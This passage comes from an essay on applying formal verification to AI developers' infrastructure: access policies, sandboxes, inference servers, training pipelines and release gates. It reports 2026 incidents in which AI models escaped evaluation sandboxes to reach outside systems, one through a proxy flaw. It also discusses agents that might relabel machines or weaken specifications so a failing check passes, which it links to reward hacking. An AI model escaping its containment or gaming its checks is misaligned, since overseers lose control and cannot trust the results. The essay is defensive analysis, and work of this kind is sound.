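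Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it shows whether the code is correct. If one model writes the description of the code, the rules and the proof, the checker examines only the proof. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers believe that experts are still necessary, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

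Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, is more optimistic. He has a similar commercial interest, as a founder of the verification start-up &Truth. He told Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, that the methods behind recent mathematical results can also verify software. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics, because someone must first specify how an application should behave, and designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

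An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much the missing rule matters. The company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects with 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. In half the trials, the model also received the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how many bugs it rediscovered:

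| Method | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

An informal proof is an argument in words that no proof assistant checks. The model reasoned well enough to find every bug once it was told what to look for. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the code was known to break each rule, and a developer writing a specification doesn't have that hint.

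Newer models are better at working out the rules themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because later models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the results still improved, with the three models finding none, one and five respectively.

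Keles, who describes himself as very optimistic about formal verification, complains that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". The two laboratories describe their own results more narrowly. Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of errors, and that each guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. It similarly warns that the paper, the Lean proof and the running code for FlashProve, its tool for proving which model wrote a reply, may not match exactly. Kohli and Chaudhuri claim that Signal's core code delivers the protections "our experts specified".

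The objection is more serious for Signal than for the 123 libraries, because a description of an attacker can easily omit something, while "does not crash" is hard to get badly wrong. For example, if the specification assumed that attackers never resend old messages, Lean would accept a proof of confidentiality even if resending one revealed a key. To address this, DeepMind had experts review every specification and tested two of the errors that had occurred in practice. It is also publishing the specifications and the proof, so cryptographers outside the company can look for omissions in the 26,000 lines whose accuracy Lean cannot check.

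## Which failures of AI infrastructure a proof could have prevented

AI developers also depend on their own infrastructure code. It determines who can read a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), what a test machine can connect to, and how servers turn a request into an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several 2025 and 2026 failures in this code. A proof could have prevented some of them. For one failure, a simple connection test would probably have worked as well as a proof. For another, a proof about the source code would have succeeded even though the compiler was producing wrong results.

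### Properties worth proving

| Part | A property worth proving | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Access policies | Only named staff and services can read the weights | Solvers, as in Amazon's Zelkova |
| Networks | No path leads from a test machine to the internet | Solvers or model checking, applied to the network's settings |
| Sandboxes | A program inside cannot read or change memory outside | Proof assistant, applied to a small isolation layer |
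| Inference servers | No request causes a run-time error, and no reply contains another user's data | Abstract interpretation for the errors, deductive verification for the separation of users |
| Compilers | The compiled program computes what the source code describes | A proved compiler, or an automatic comparison after each compilation |
| Training pipelines | A model's reward does not depend on its private reasoning | Type checking, plus a proof about one small function |
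| Weight storage | A server receives the decryption key only if it runs approved software | Model checking of the key exchange, deductive verification of its code |

Access policies and networks are the easiest to check because their settings are data. A team can write a rule once and apply it to every new configuration, as railway companies do with track data. The other properties are harder to check because they concern programs, some of which are large and change often.

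A simple-sounding property can be difficult to state for an inference server. Suppose a team wants to prove that one user's request never affects another user's answer. Servers process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the server adds numbers. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A correct server can therefore give a slightly different answer because someone else sent a request at the same moment. The specification would have to allow this effect but still forbid leaks of one user's data to another.

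### Test machines with an open path to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some machines used in its cybersecurity evaluations had internet access when they should have been sealed off, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open access, which neither company had noticed, to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

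A tool can check a network for such paths by following its permitted connections. Take this configuration, in which each machine can pass on traffic it receives:

```
test machine   ->  file store
file store     ->  update server
update server  ->  internet
```

No single rule connects the test machine to the internet, so someone who reads the rules one at a time may see nothing wrong. The tool starts with the set {test machine} and keeps adding whatever the machines in the set can connect to. It adds the file store, then the update server, then the internet, and reports the path as a counterexample. If the set stops growing before it includes the internet, the tool has proved that the configuration allows no such path. Real rules also specify addresses and types of traffic, which solvers can handle.

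This check would have detected the fault if someone had run it on the partner's actual settings. But a proof was probably unnecessary. Anthropic describes the access as an open path, so a short program that tried to contact a few outside addresses from the test machine would probably have revealed it too. A proof is more useful when a path exists only for unusual destinations or through several other machines.

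The instructions to Claude already specified in words that it had no internet access, but the two companies understood the setup differently. If Irregular had written a formal rule that allowed internet access, its network would have passed the check. For a proof to prevent the failure, both companies would have had to agree on one rule, and Anthropic would have had to see the result.

Checking saved configurations could also have helped afterwards. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found more runs with internet access that this search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026. If the settings for every run had been saved, a tool could have listed every environment with a path to the internet, without relying on anyone's beliefs about which ones had access.

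Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A review of its internal evaluations found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised. The company now asks testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Its own computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, and an automated review checks changes to infrastructure code before they are merged. Its monitoring can also stop a model during a run. The listed measures do not include formal proof.

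### The flaw in OpenAI's package proxy

OpenAI's incident, also disclosed in July 2026, is a harder case because the network was configured as intended. OpenAI runs some training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. According to *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026), the sandbox involved had one permitted network path, to an internal proxy that stored copies of open-source software packages. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy software, Artifactory. Its maker, JFrog, has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

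A rule that no path may lead from the sandbox to the internet would have failed from the start, because the proxy needs a connection to fetch new packages. Engineers would have had to make an exception:

*every path from the sandbox to the internet goes through the proxy*

As far as the published accounts show, this was true. A network check would have included the proxy in its trusted base and passed.

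To rule out the escape, someone would also have had to prove that the proxy sends nothing to the internet except valid package requests. This specification is short in English, but it needs an exact definition of a valid request, and the proof would have to cover a commercial product that OpenAI did not write. A more limited proof might have been enough if the flaw was a memory error, the kind of fault that Anthropic and Theorem ruled out in 123 libraries. If it was a logic error, such as a missing permission check, only a written rule about permissions would have exposed it.

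Probably no one would have written this specification beforehand. It would have been easier for OpenAI to reduce the amount of software it had to trust, by copying the necessary packages into a store with no internet connection and letting the sandbox read only from there. The simple rule would then hold without an exception, and a flaw in the store's software would not by itself open a path to the internet. The drawback is that someone must predict which packages a task will need.

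### Training on private reasoning by accident

In spring 2026 Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments.

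One way to make this mistake is to pass the reasoning to the program that scores the answer. The opposite property is easy to state. If two transcripts t₁ and t₂ contain the same answer but different reasoning, they must receive the same reward:

answer(t₁) = answer(t₂) ⇒ reward(t₁) = reward(t₂)

This property has the same form as the confidentiality property that Amazon proved for the Nitro Isolation Engine, with the reasoning as the secret. A team could enforce most of it without Amazon's methods by defining one data type for whole transcripts and another for answers, and allowing scoring programs to accept only answers. The compiler would then reject any code that passed a transcript to a scoring program. The team would have to prove only that the function that extracts the answer leaves out the reasoning. If the scoring program is itself a language model, its scores may vary at random,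 so the property should apply to the program's input.

This may be the best case for proof among the recorded failures. Anthropic already knew the rule, it applied to every environment, and breaking it caused no crash that would have alerted anyone. The check would still miss cases where a model repeats its reasoning in its answer.

Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month starting in April, and now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, though it does not describe the specification as formal. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Few of these problems can be defined by a precise rule. For example, whether a model can earn the reward without doing the task depends on what counts as doing the task, which differs between environments.

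### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

**Misrouted requests.** Anthropic ran separate servers for contexts (the text a model takes into account) of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, some short requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to these servers by mistake. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August it reached 16 percent in the worst hour. The missing property was:

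length(request) ≤ limit ⇒ the request goes to a short-context server

A solver could check that the routing rules never send a short request to the larger kind of server, just as Zelkova checks access policies, and a team could rerun the check after every change. But it isn't clear that anyone would have thought of this property. An engineer would probably write the opposite rule, that a long request never goes to a server that cannot hold it, because that danger is obvious. A short request fits on either kind of server, so sending it to the larger one may look harmless.

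**Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A suitable specification would compare the optimised program with a slower, simpler one and require that, for every input and every token t,

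| p_fast(t) − p_simple(t) | ≤ ε

for some small number ε. Anthropic already aims for equivalent results on all its hardware, so it would have had a reason to write this. The proof is the obstacle. A large model performs billions of floating-point operations for each token, and a bound that assumed the worst possible rounding at every step would probably be too loose to use. Random comparisons of the two programs, like those the Cedar team runs every night, are more practical. Anthropic responded by adding tests that look for unexpected characters.

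The last fault was a compiler bug that affected how the next token was chosen. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token. The program calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, XLA, converted some of the operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Suppose one step finds that the highest probability is 0.501, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. In the 16-bit format, 0.501 is rounded to 0.5. If the second step compares this rounded probability with 0.501, it rejects the most probable token.

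Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in August 2025 with code that fixed the rounding problem. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in an operation that quickly finds an approximate list of the most probable tokens. The list was completely wrong for some batch sizes and model configurations.

Here Anthropic had every reason to write a specification, because it had seen almost the same failure eight months earlier:

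*the list always contains the most probable token*

The bug was in the compiler, so a proof about the source code would not have helped. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Ruling out the fault would have required a verified compiler for TPUs or a check of the compiled program, such as the one seL4 has for some processors.

Checking the list while the program runs would have taken much less work than a proof. After making the list, the program can look through all the tokens once and confirm that none outside the list is more probable than the best one inside it. With 100,000 tokens this takes about 100,000 comparisons, far less computation than calculating the probabilities. The check would catch a wrong list whether the source code, the compiler or the chip caused the error, unless the compiler also made a mistake in the check. Anthropic eventually switched to an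 exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which had become fast enough to use.

Some declines in quality have no specification that a proof could use, because nobody can state "answers should be at least as good as before" precisely enough for a solver or a proof assistant. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from 2026 to three changes to Claude Code and related products, and reports that the inference layer was working properly.

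### RAND's plans for verified infrastructure

A June 2026 study by the American research institute RAND examines the wider question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The study is listed in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

RAND also funds a practical trial, described in Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. plan to verify part of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. They will use AI to try to prove that about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel, which handle the exchange that sets up a connection, are memory safe and follow the protocol. They aim to do this in less time than people would need by hand. Success would give AI developers a verified component for their networks, but it wouldn't prevent an administrator from opening the wrong network path.

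A much more ambitious proposal followed in August, when RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for facilities that protect a trained model from the most capable state attackers. The design divides the data centre into strictly separated areas and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Formally verified protocols control the exchanges between areas. The design also keeps features to a minimum and applies formal methods to the components that need the most assurance, down to the circuits.

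Diodes are useful because they do not depend on software to block the reverse direction. But an inference service has to receive prompts and send back replies, so data must flow both ways. A proof can show that only messages in the format of a reply leave the service, but not that the replies contain no secrets. A limit on the amount of outgoing data would help and is easy to specify. A model with 400 billion parameters of 4 bits each occupies 200 gigabytes, so an attacker who could send out one gigabyte a day would need 200 days to steal it.

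RAND says that such data centres can be built today with proven technologies, but it also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its claim applies more to the components than to a finished facility. The design imposes severe restrictions, with limited outside connections, fixed software and few people allowed to enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that these restrictions limit its general use.

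Software that doesn't change is much easier to prove correct, because engineers need to prove it only once. Commercial AI services keep changing their software. Anthropic, for example, made at least three changes to its servers between 25 and 29 August 2025, and each contributed to the faults described above.

### FlashProve checks replies instead of code

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype, on 2 November 2026. It lets a customer check which model produced a reply, and the word "proof" has a different meaning here. A formal proof about a program covers every input, while FlashProve generates a separate cryptographic proof for each reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes the procedure:

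1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. It sends a proof with each reply.
3. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

It may seem surprising that a customer can check a calculation without repeating it. A method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this is possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. Freivalds instead chooses a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

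A·(B·r) = C·r

This takes about 3n² steps. For n = 4,000, that is 48 million instead of 64 billion. A wrong C passes the test at most half the time, so 20 tests reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million. FlashProve needs more complex mathematics, because the customer must not see the weights and the proof must be small enough to send.

Anthropic's team used Lean to prove three properties of the method. Completeness means that an honest provider's proofs pass the check, and soundness that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The method is also zero-knowledge, which means that a proof reveals nothing about the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports what assurance each part of the system has:

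| Part | Assurance |
|---|---|
| The protocol on paper | Lean proofs of the three properties, which people must compare with the paper |
| Slow verifier, written in Lean | Lean proof that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem |
| Fast verifier, written in C++ | Same result as the slow one on every test proof |
| Prover, which the provider runs | Ordinary audit |

The unverified prover is less of a problem for customers than for providers. If a bug makes it produce a wrong proof, a correct verifier will reject it. But the same bug might put information about the weights into the proof, so a customer could learn something that the Lean theorem seems to rule out. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak such information.

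*Sable* (2026) presents a similar system, developed outside Anthropic, that is not zero-knowledge. It estimates that leaks from proofs of this kind would add up to reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. *Sable* also confirms that FlashProve's proofs are smaller than its own, by a factor of 6 to 27.

### What a FlashProve proof costs

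Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. A 1,024-token request needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, and the provider must repeat this after about 16 million requests.

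By Anthropic's account, FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours with the same model. Proving still takes about 72 times as much graphics processor time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used inference server, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

A provider could reduce the computing time that proofs require by proving only a sample of its replies. If it proved one in a thousand, the extra time would be about 7 to 9 percent of the time it spends processing prompts. An outside checker would have to choose the sample after the provider had recorded its replies. Otherwise the provider could use the promised model only when it expected a check.

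In principle, this kind of check could have exposed two of the 2025 faults, the corrupted output and the compiler bug. If a customer had requested the most probable token at each step, the proof would have failed whenever the server returned a different one, even if nobody suspected the compiler. A proof of the model's identity would not have helped with the open network or the package proxy.

The prototype could not yet do this for a service like Claude. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and requires a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The version of the model it covers calculates with whole numbers and chooses tokens without randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with this version. None matched the whole-number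 version's first choice of token at every position, although nobody had substituted another model.

A provider that wanted exact proofs would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. FlashProve also has a looser check that tolerates some differences, but a dishonest provider could alter a reply within that margin. The start-up Attestable's competing system has a longer limit, 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, though it also converts part of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. Anthropic labels FlashProve's code an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

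## How formal checks could enter an AI developer's releases

An AI developer that wanted to check its infrastructure code before each release could borrow most of the process from other companies. Facebook checks code during review, Amazon reruns proofs in continuous integration, and Microsoft required a clean result before Windows 7 drivers shipped. The developer could combine these practices into three successive stages. The main running cost would probably be staff time spent on alarms, because computers are cheap by comparison and AI agents can already do some of the proof work.

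### Three stages from a change to a release

| Stage | What runs | Time allowed | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | Rules about access policies and network settings, type checks, a bug finder, short proofs about the changed code | About 15 minutes | The change has to wait |
| Every night | All proofs, sound analysis of whole programs, random comparisons of fast code with a simpler version | About 8 hours | The code's owner gets a task in the morning |
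| Before a release | Everything again, on the exact code and settings that will ship | A day or two | The release has to wait |

The first limit matters most because Facebook's programmers rarely acted on alarms that arrived after code review. Fifteen minutes is also about how long the iFACTS developers needed to rerun their proof after a small change.

The team must decide in advance what happens if a check runs out of time. For a rule about access or networks, it is safest to treat a missing answer as a violation, as Amazon does when it checks whether storage is public. A long proof can run overnight, but it must pass before the release.

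The last stage repeats earlier work because the quick checks reuse old results and look mainly at what changed. Someone may also have altered a live machine by hand, so its settings no longer match the files the team checked. The team should use the same solver versions throughout and test new ones overnight alongside the old, since an upgrade can make old proofs time out.

The first run of the checks will raise many alarms in old code. The team can record these as a baseline, as Coverity's customers did, and block only code that raises new ones. The baseline needs an end date, and it should not apply to rules where a single violation would be seriously dangerous.

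Each permitted exception needs a waiver that records the rule, the place in the code, the reason, who approved it and when it expires. Each specification also needs a named owner, who approves waivers and any changes to the specification. The owner should not be the person who wrote the code change that failed the check.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for whole training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Several managers could each veto the run.

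### One rule from start to finish

Suppose the rule is that no evaluation machine may reach the public internet. To state it in logic, let link(x, y) mean that the network settings allow x to open a connection to y. Then reach(x, y) holds if link(x, y) holds, or if there is some z with link(x, z) and reach(z, y). The rule is:

∀ m, d · evaluation(m) ∧ public(d) ⇒ ¬ reach(m, d)

In words, no chain of permitted connections leads from an evaluation machine m to a public address d. The definition makes the worst-case assumption that every machine passes on whatever it receives. This can cause false alarms, but it means the check doesn't depend on how each machine's software behaves.

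The check reads the following settings:

```
evaluation machines:  10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255
staff machines:       10.50.0.0 to 10.50.255.255
package store:        10.30.0.5
web gateway:          10.40.0.9

1. allow  evaluation machines -> 10.30.0.0 to 10.30.255.255
2. allow  staff machines      -> 10.40.0.9
3. allow  10.40.0.9           -> every public address
   block everything else
```

The search starts from the evaluation machines, and rule 1 leads to the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.30. No rule allows a connection from any of those addresses, so the search stops without finding a public address. This proves that no evaluation machine can reach a public address under these rules. The proof covers every pair of evaluation machine and public address, more than 200 trillion in all.

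Now a team sets up a second package store at 10.31.0.5. An engineer wants the evaluation machines to use it and widens rule 1 to cover all internal addresses:

```
- 1. allow  evaluation machines -> 10.30.0.0 to 10.30.255.255
+ 1. allow  evaluation machines -> 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255
```

A reviewer could easily approve this, since the line mentions only internal addresses. The solver looks for an address a that rule 1 allows as a destination and rule 3 allows as a starting point:

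10.0.0.0 ≤ a ≤ 10.255.255.255 ∧ a = 10.40.0.9

The old range had no solution, but the new one includes the gateway. The tool blocks the change and returns a counterexample:

```
evaluation machine reaches the internet:
10.20.0.1 -> 10.40.0.9   allowed by rule 1 (this change)
10.40.0.9 -> 8.8.8.8     allowed by rule 3
```

The engineer can fix this by listing the addresses of the two stores instead of a range. A simple connection test would probably have revealed the open path in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, but it would miss this one. A program that tries to contact 8.8.8.8 directly from an evaluation machine fails both before and after the change, and only a program that tries the gateway gets out.

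If one evaluation needs a particular website, the owner can approve a waiver for that machine and that address, and the check then skips only that pair. The team should also keep the faulty settings as a permanent test and confirm every night that the tool still rejects them. If the tool ever accepts them, someone has broken it or weakened the rule.

The check has several blind spots:

- **Machines with the wrong label.** If someone runs an evaluation on a staff machine, the rule doesn't apply to it. A second rule can require the scheduling software to start evaluations only on addresses that begin with 10.20.
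- **Settings it doesn't read.** These include a testing partner's network and any change made by hand after the check. The overnight run should therefore read the settings from the live equipment.
- **Traffic missing from the model.** Machines usually look up internet names through a separate server, which passes the question on to servers outside. A program can hide data in the names it asks for, so the model must include this route.
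- **Faults in the software that enforces the settings.** The check takes for granted that the firewall blocks what its settings tell it to block.

OpenAI already has nearly the same rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it now cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. To test this, it has teams of its strongest models try to get out. A developer has good reason to use both methods, because such attacks can expose a faulty firewall, which the settings check cannot, while the settings check would find any path the settings allow, even if the models did not try it.

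### What the checks would cost

A simple model of the weekly cost has three terms:

cost = computing per change × changes + alarms × triage time + proof repair

Triage is the work of deciding whether an alarm is real and who should deal with it. The table uses assumed numbers, except that the computing time per check is what Microsoft's driver rules needed in the run on 100 drivers:

| Term | Assumption | 50 rules | 200 rules |
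|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2,000 changes a week, 1.8 core-minutes per check | 3,000 core-hours | 12,000 core-hours |
| Triage | 2 alarms per rule a week, 15 minutes each | 25 working hours | 100 working hours |
| Proof repair | 1 broken proof a week for every 25 rules, 6 hours each | 12 working hours | 48 working hours |

At 5 cents per core-hour and $100 per working hour, 50 rules would cost $150 in computing, $2,500 in triage and $1,200 in repairs each week. With 200 rules, triage alone would occupy two and a half full-time engineers. These estimates leave out the work of writing the rules, which took Microsoft's team years.

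AI assistance most clearly reduces the time people spend on proof repair. If an agent repairs each proof and a person spends an hour reviewing the result, the 48 hours of work for 200 rules fall to 8, though running the agent also costs money. Ochem's repair of his old SPARK proof took about that long. Category Labs, which works on blockchain software, estimates a similar saving for a new proof. Its engineers spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. They now guess that agents could do over 95 percent of that proof and cut the time to less than a week, but they did not repeat the work to test this.

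An agent can also sort alarms and suggest which ones are false, but if it wrongly dismisses a real one, the error ships. AI may increase the time spent on triage, because agents write more code. If changes and alarms both doubled, 200 rules would take 200 hours a week. More precise rules are a better way to save time. If each rule raised half an alarm a week, 200 rules would take 25 hours a week, the same as 50 rules at the original rate.

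### Why some experts expect this to become practical

Kleppmann argues that proofs are rare because, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than proving that there are none. This is partly because the bugs hurt users rather than developers. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would change this comparison by making proofs much cheaper and by producing code that people would rather not review by hand. Ten months later, Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 libraries supported his prediction about cheaper proofs. It doesn't show that proofs now cost less than the bugs they prevent, since that depends on the software.

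Kathleen Fisher, who led a programme on secure military software at the American defence research agency DARPA, and Byron Cook, a vice president at Amazon, make a more modest case. In *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Fisher compares today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She says the sensible next step is to close and lock them, which is still far from total security. She also says that much of the skill lies in choosing how much to prove about each piece of code.

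Cook recommends starting with a few properties that a system must always have. His examples are that no password or key ever appears in a log, that all stored data is encrypted, and that certain data never leaves a region. Programmers or AI models can then write any code that keeps to them. He also suggests turning each security incident into a new property. AI developers already have incidents to use, and Anthropic's network incidents lead directly to the internet rule above. A rule drawn from one incident won't prevent a different kind, but the list of rules grows over time. Both speakers have worked on these methods for years, and Amazon sells products based on them, so they are not neutral. Still, following their advice takes far less work than proving a whole system correct.

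*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly recommends starting with small, widely used code bases of under 200,000 lines and having a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. It describes attempts on much larger code as riskier and recommends combining formal verification with other measures that scale up sooner.

The verification company Galois is optimistic too, but argues in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that nobody can yet measure progress well enough. Language models may have seen published proofs in training, so a high score can reflect memory instead of reasoning. According to Galois, models still struggle on existing benchmarks to break a problem into parts, find invariants, repair proofs and sustain long tasks. It wants new benchmarks to include code that keeps changing, concurrent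 code and ambiguous specifications, all of which AI developers have. Galois is building two benchmarks, so it benefits if others agree.

An AI developer could run its own test without waiting for a public benchmark. It could prove a property of last year's version of some internal code, replay the year's changes one by one, and count how often an agent repairs the proof without help. The proofs couldn't be in the model's training data, because they would be unpublished.

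### Changing code, GPUs and missing specifications

AI developers change their code every day, which is the most obvious obstacle to verifying it. Four of the 29 practitioners whose interviews Brugger and colleagues analysed said that verification suits code that changes little, and the researchers found no mature solution for keeping proofs up to date. This is much less of a problem for rules about settings. The internet rule has no proof to repair, because the tool searches the new settings from scratch each time. For code, the best evidence that proofs can keep up with changes comes from s2n, where engineers seldom had to update the proofs by hand. AI-written proofs have less of a track record, since the library proofs that Smith describes show that agents can write proofs on a huge scale, but not how much work it takes to maintain them.

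GPU code and other concurrent code are harder to prove correct because their results can depend on the order in which threads finish, and a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. Anthropic's library proofs cover only single-threaded programs, as РБК-Украина notes, and Help Net Security reports no formal proof for the part of FlashProve that runs on the GPU. Amazon proved the locks in the Nitro Isolation Engine correct, so proofs about small concurrent components are possible. For other GPU and concurrent code, the practical choice today is to compare its results with those of a simpler program on random inputs. An AI developer should therefore not plan on proving its model-serving code correct any time soon, but it can still check which machines that code runs on and who has access to them.

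A proof also needs a specification, and most infrastructure code has none. Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications will become the main challenge, but he thinks it is much quicker than writing proofs by hand, and that AI can help translate between ordinary language and logic. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested this on Clever, a Lean benchmark. Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems.

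The result is impressive, but Clever consists of short programming exercises that come with a description of what the program should do. Claude had to translate that description, but an infrastructure team often has to work out what it wants its software to do, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025. Cook's method of collecting rules from incidents helps, though only after something has gone wrong.

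### Agents that weaken a specification to pass

If an AI agent has to make a failing check pass, changing the specification may be easier than fixing the code. In the internet example, an agent could change a machine's label from "evaluation" to "testing". The rule would then no longer apply to that machine, so the check would pass with the path to the internet still open.

The closest evidence that this could happen is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to clean up training data that rewards such behaviour and to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A release gate shouldn't depend on better training, though it may make the problem rarer.

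A stronger defence is to limit what agents can change. They may edit code and proofs, while specifications, waivers and machine labels are kept separately, where only the named owner can approve a change. The overnight test with the faulty settings also helps, because it might show a weakened rule accepting them. Someone should also compare the list of assumptions behind each theorem with the previous day's list. Together these measures let the reviewer read a few lines instead of a whole change, but they don't help if the owner approves those lines without understanding them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of using Claude Code with a proof assistant, found that the model could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. An owner with that expertise would be best placed to notice a weakened rule.

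### Where demand could come from

AI-written code is the strongest commercial reason to adopt these checks. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human review can then become the bottleneck, as it has at Jane Street. Proofs could reduce the amount of human review needed, but so could more tests and review by other AI models, which need no formal specification and are easier to introduce.

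OpenAI's call for safety cases could create a different kind of demand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

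The Indian Express and IT之家 list measures from these guidelines, including attacks on the company's own sandboxes, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and an automatic pause if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. Neither list includes formal proof, but it would suit one measure well, which is OpenAI's aim of preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic accidentally let graders see such reasoning in 2026, and a compiler could largely prevent this through types. A developer could include the result of such a check in its safety case as evidence for that one claim. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves between stages of development, which would be a natural time for the full run.

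Regulation might eventually require more. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders went further in December and proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each set capability limit. They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the models, but they left open how anyone would enforce the limits. As reported, neither proposal specifies mathematical proof as the way to show that a safeguard works.

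Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 could indirectly encourage formal checks. An auditor can examine a company's safeguards through documents, interviews and tests, without a formal proof. But a developer that had saved its network settings and written its rule on internet access in formal logic could give both to the auditor, who could rerun the check independently. The rerun would be more convincing than a statement that the machines were offline, and would take little time once the tool was set up.

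Airbus chose its formal verification tools for the certification credit it could get by using them, which suggests that a similar incentive would do the most to bring formal checks into AI releases. AI developers have no such incentive yet. OpenAI's framework or a future law could create one by stating which claims a company could support with a machine-checked proof, and which tests or reviews it could then skip.
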